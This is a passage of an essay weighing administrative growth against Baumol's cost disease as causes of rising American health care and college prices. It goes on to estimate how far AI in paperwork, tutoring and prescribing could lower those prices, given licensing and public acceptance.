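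That rules out administration as the main cause, but it could still have contributed. Himmelstein and Woolhandler estimate that the administrative share was 22% in 1983 and 34% in 2017. If the share was already 22% in 1960 and had stayed there, while all other spending grew as it did, spending per person would have reached about $8,800 instead of $10,363. On those assumptions, the rising share explains about a sixth of the increase. That fraction is probably too high, because their estimates leave out retail drugs and other sectors with less paperwork.

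Administration's share of spending has risen less in higher education. Helland and Tabarrok found that it stayed between 15.7% and 17.0% at public colleges from 1980 to 2014, with no clear trend. They used federal data, which Kay and Honeycutt think understate administrative growth. But even by Kay and Honeycutt's figures, that growth accounts for less than a third of the rise in college costs. The real cost per student rose from $21,500 in 2010 to $32,000 in 2021. A 3-point increase in administration's share of spending would account for $960 of that $10,500 rise, and a 9-point increase, their highest payroll estimate, would account for about $2,900. Both are high estimates, because they set forty years of administrative growth against eleven years of rising costs.

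### The case for cost disease

Helland and Tabarrok blame rising prices on Baumol's cost disease. Their first argument is that costs rose steadily under very different conditions. Between 1950 and 2016, the real price of college rose almost sixfold and that of schools more than fivefold. Colleges compete for students, while most American schoolchildren attend a public school that faces little competition. It would be odd if waste had grown at the same pace in both.

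Their second argument is about pay. Doctors' real incomes tripled after 1960 and the number of doctors per person more than doubled, so the country spends over six times as much on doctors as it did then. In schools, spending per teacher rose 2.6 times between 1950 and 2013, and schools hired more teachers per student. If all other school spending had grown in proportion to spending on teachers, the total would closely match what schools actually spent.

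In *Why Are the Prices So Damn High?*, Eric Helland and Alex Tabarrok also compared about 139 industries between 1987 and 2016. Prices rose most where productivity grew slowest and where the most workers had college degrees. Industries with more new regulation didn't raise their prices noticeably more, and growing market concentration mattered little. The book was published by the Mercatus Center, a research center that favors free markets, so they had no obvious reason to play down the effects of regulation.

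Bryan Caplan, an economist at the same university, accepts their facts but not their interpretation. In *Why the Prices Are So Damn High*, he argues that something can cause change even if it stays constant. His example is a 1960 law that caps rents at $500 a month, which has no effect while rents are lower but causes a housing shortage decades later. In the same way, old licensing rules could push up medical prices more and more as demand grows. He doubts that cost disease explains even half of the price rise in health care and education. According to Caplan, Tabarrok replied that he agreed with many of his points, including that more immigration would lower health care prices.

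Kling also blames government, arguing in *Tabarrok and the Baumol effect, reconsidered* that it subsidizes demand for these services while restricting their supply. He acknowledges that health spending has risen at about the same rate in most rich countries, which is awkward for this view. But patients in most of them also pay little out of pocket, so their policies may be more alike than they look. Kling adds that if cost disease were the explanation, real incomes should have risen across the whole economy, but the gains seem to have gone largely to people who provide health care and education.

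Cost disease probably explains a large part of the long rise in prices, and it explains the similarity between schools, colleges and medicine better than waste does. The argument that regulation raised prices is harder to settle because nobody can observe American medicine without licensing.

Hospitals and universities may still be inefficient. If a tenth of a hospital's budget was waste in 1960 and a tenth is waste today, waste didn't cause the ninefold growth in spending, but removing it would still lower the bill by a tenth. In *Cost divergence* (2019), the economist John Cochrane sees signs of massive bloat at a typical university, school system or hospital. Helland and Tabarrok themselves say that American medicine has plenty of waste and that an office-based doctor in the United States needs about twice as many administrative workers as one in Canada. The history of prices is therefore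 a poor guide to how much AI could save on paperwork, but it does suggest that prices would start rising again afterwards, from a lower level.

### AI in care and teaching

Helland and Tabarrok's book ends with ways to make services such as teaching and medicine cheaper, mainly by tying them to a technology that keeps improving. One critical *Book Review* is therefore a little unfair when it says their explanation amounts to saying that such services obviously can't get cheaper.

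The book describes a computer lab at Virginia Tech where four instructors led introductory math courses for 8,000 students a year. Students worked at their own pace and asked for help when they needed it, and more of them passed than before. The book also describes free online courses with 25,000 students, of whom 5% to 15% finish. That means 1,250 to 3,750 students finish, or 25 to 94 times the size of an ordinary class, though people who finish a free course may need less teaching than most.

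Pay for direct care is about a third of hospital spending. If AI also did 60% of direct care, with the same net saving and pass-through as in the middle case, prices would fall by another 5%, but that isn't realistic within a few years. If AI did 10% of direct care, prices would fall by about another 0.8%, much less than the saving on paperwork.

Savings could continue for longer if AI automated care and teaching as well as administration. If wages in medicine rise 2% a year faster than other prices, hospitals could keep their prices level with inflation by automating work worth 2% of their costs each year. If administration is a quarter of costs, they would run out of administrative work to automate in about 12 years. If AI could also provide care, they could continue for decades. Georgia Tech's cheap online master's degree shows how much changing the way students are taught can lower prices.

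AI tutors have had mixed results so far. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone...* (Google DeepMind, June 2026) found that eight weeks with a tutor raised math scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a typical year's progress there. Teachers ran those sessions, so the trial showed better learning but no saving on teachers. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, August 2026) found only small gains at 18 Tennessee middle schools, where students seldom used the AI tutor. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring...* (Liu and colleagues, October 2026) found that access to a tutor lowered final grades at an American university by 0.37 standard deviations. A college that replaced instructors with today's AI tutors could easily end up with lower prices but worse teaching.

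Medicine has moved more cautiously. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes a pilot in which software from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The software can choose only from a short list of creams and similar products. A doctor approves each of the first 100 prescriptions, checks the next 400 after they are issued, and then checks a weekly sample. The first patients therefore take up a doctor's time much as before, and savings come only when the state allows lighter checks.

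How fast prices fall will depend largely on licensing. American states license doctors, so a company selling AI care nationally may need permission state by state, and some politicians oppose the idea altogether. Senator Josh Hawley has argued that "only humans should advise on critical medical treatments," according to Reason's *AI Might Help Doctors Be More Efficient and Lower Medical Costs*. If Caplan is right that licensing already keeps nurses from undercutting doctors, it could keep software from doing so too.

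Professors also have a say in how fast AI takes over teaching. *What Does AI Do?*, an article from the American Association of University Professors, links administrators' enthusiasm for AI to the cost disease. Professors are already negotiating over AI in their teaching and research.

Patients and students may not want the cheaper service. Gordon Liu, a health economist at Peking University, argues in *Can AI reduce the price of healthcare?* (2025) that people generally don't want machines to replace personal care. He also notes that electric lighting took forty to fifty years to reach every home. AI is spreading faster, and many people would probably rather get an acne cream from an app than wait for an appointment. Far fewer would want software alone to tell them that they have cancer, so routine treatments are likely to become cheaper well before serious and expensive ones.
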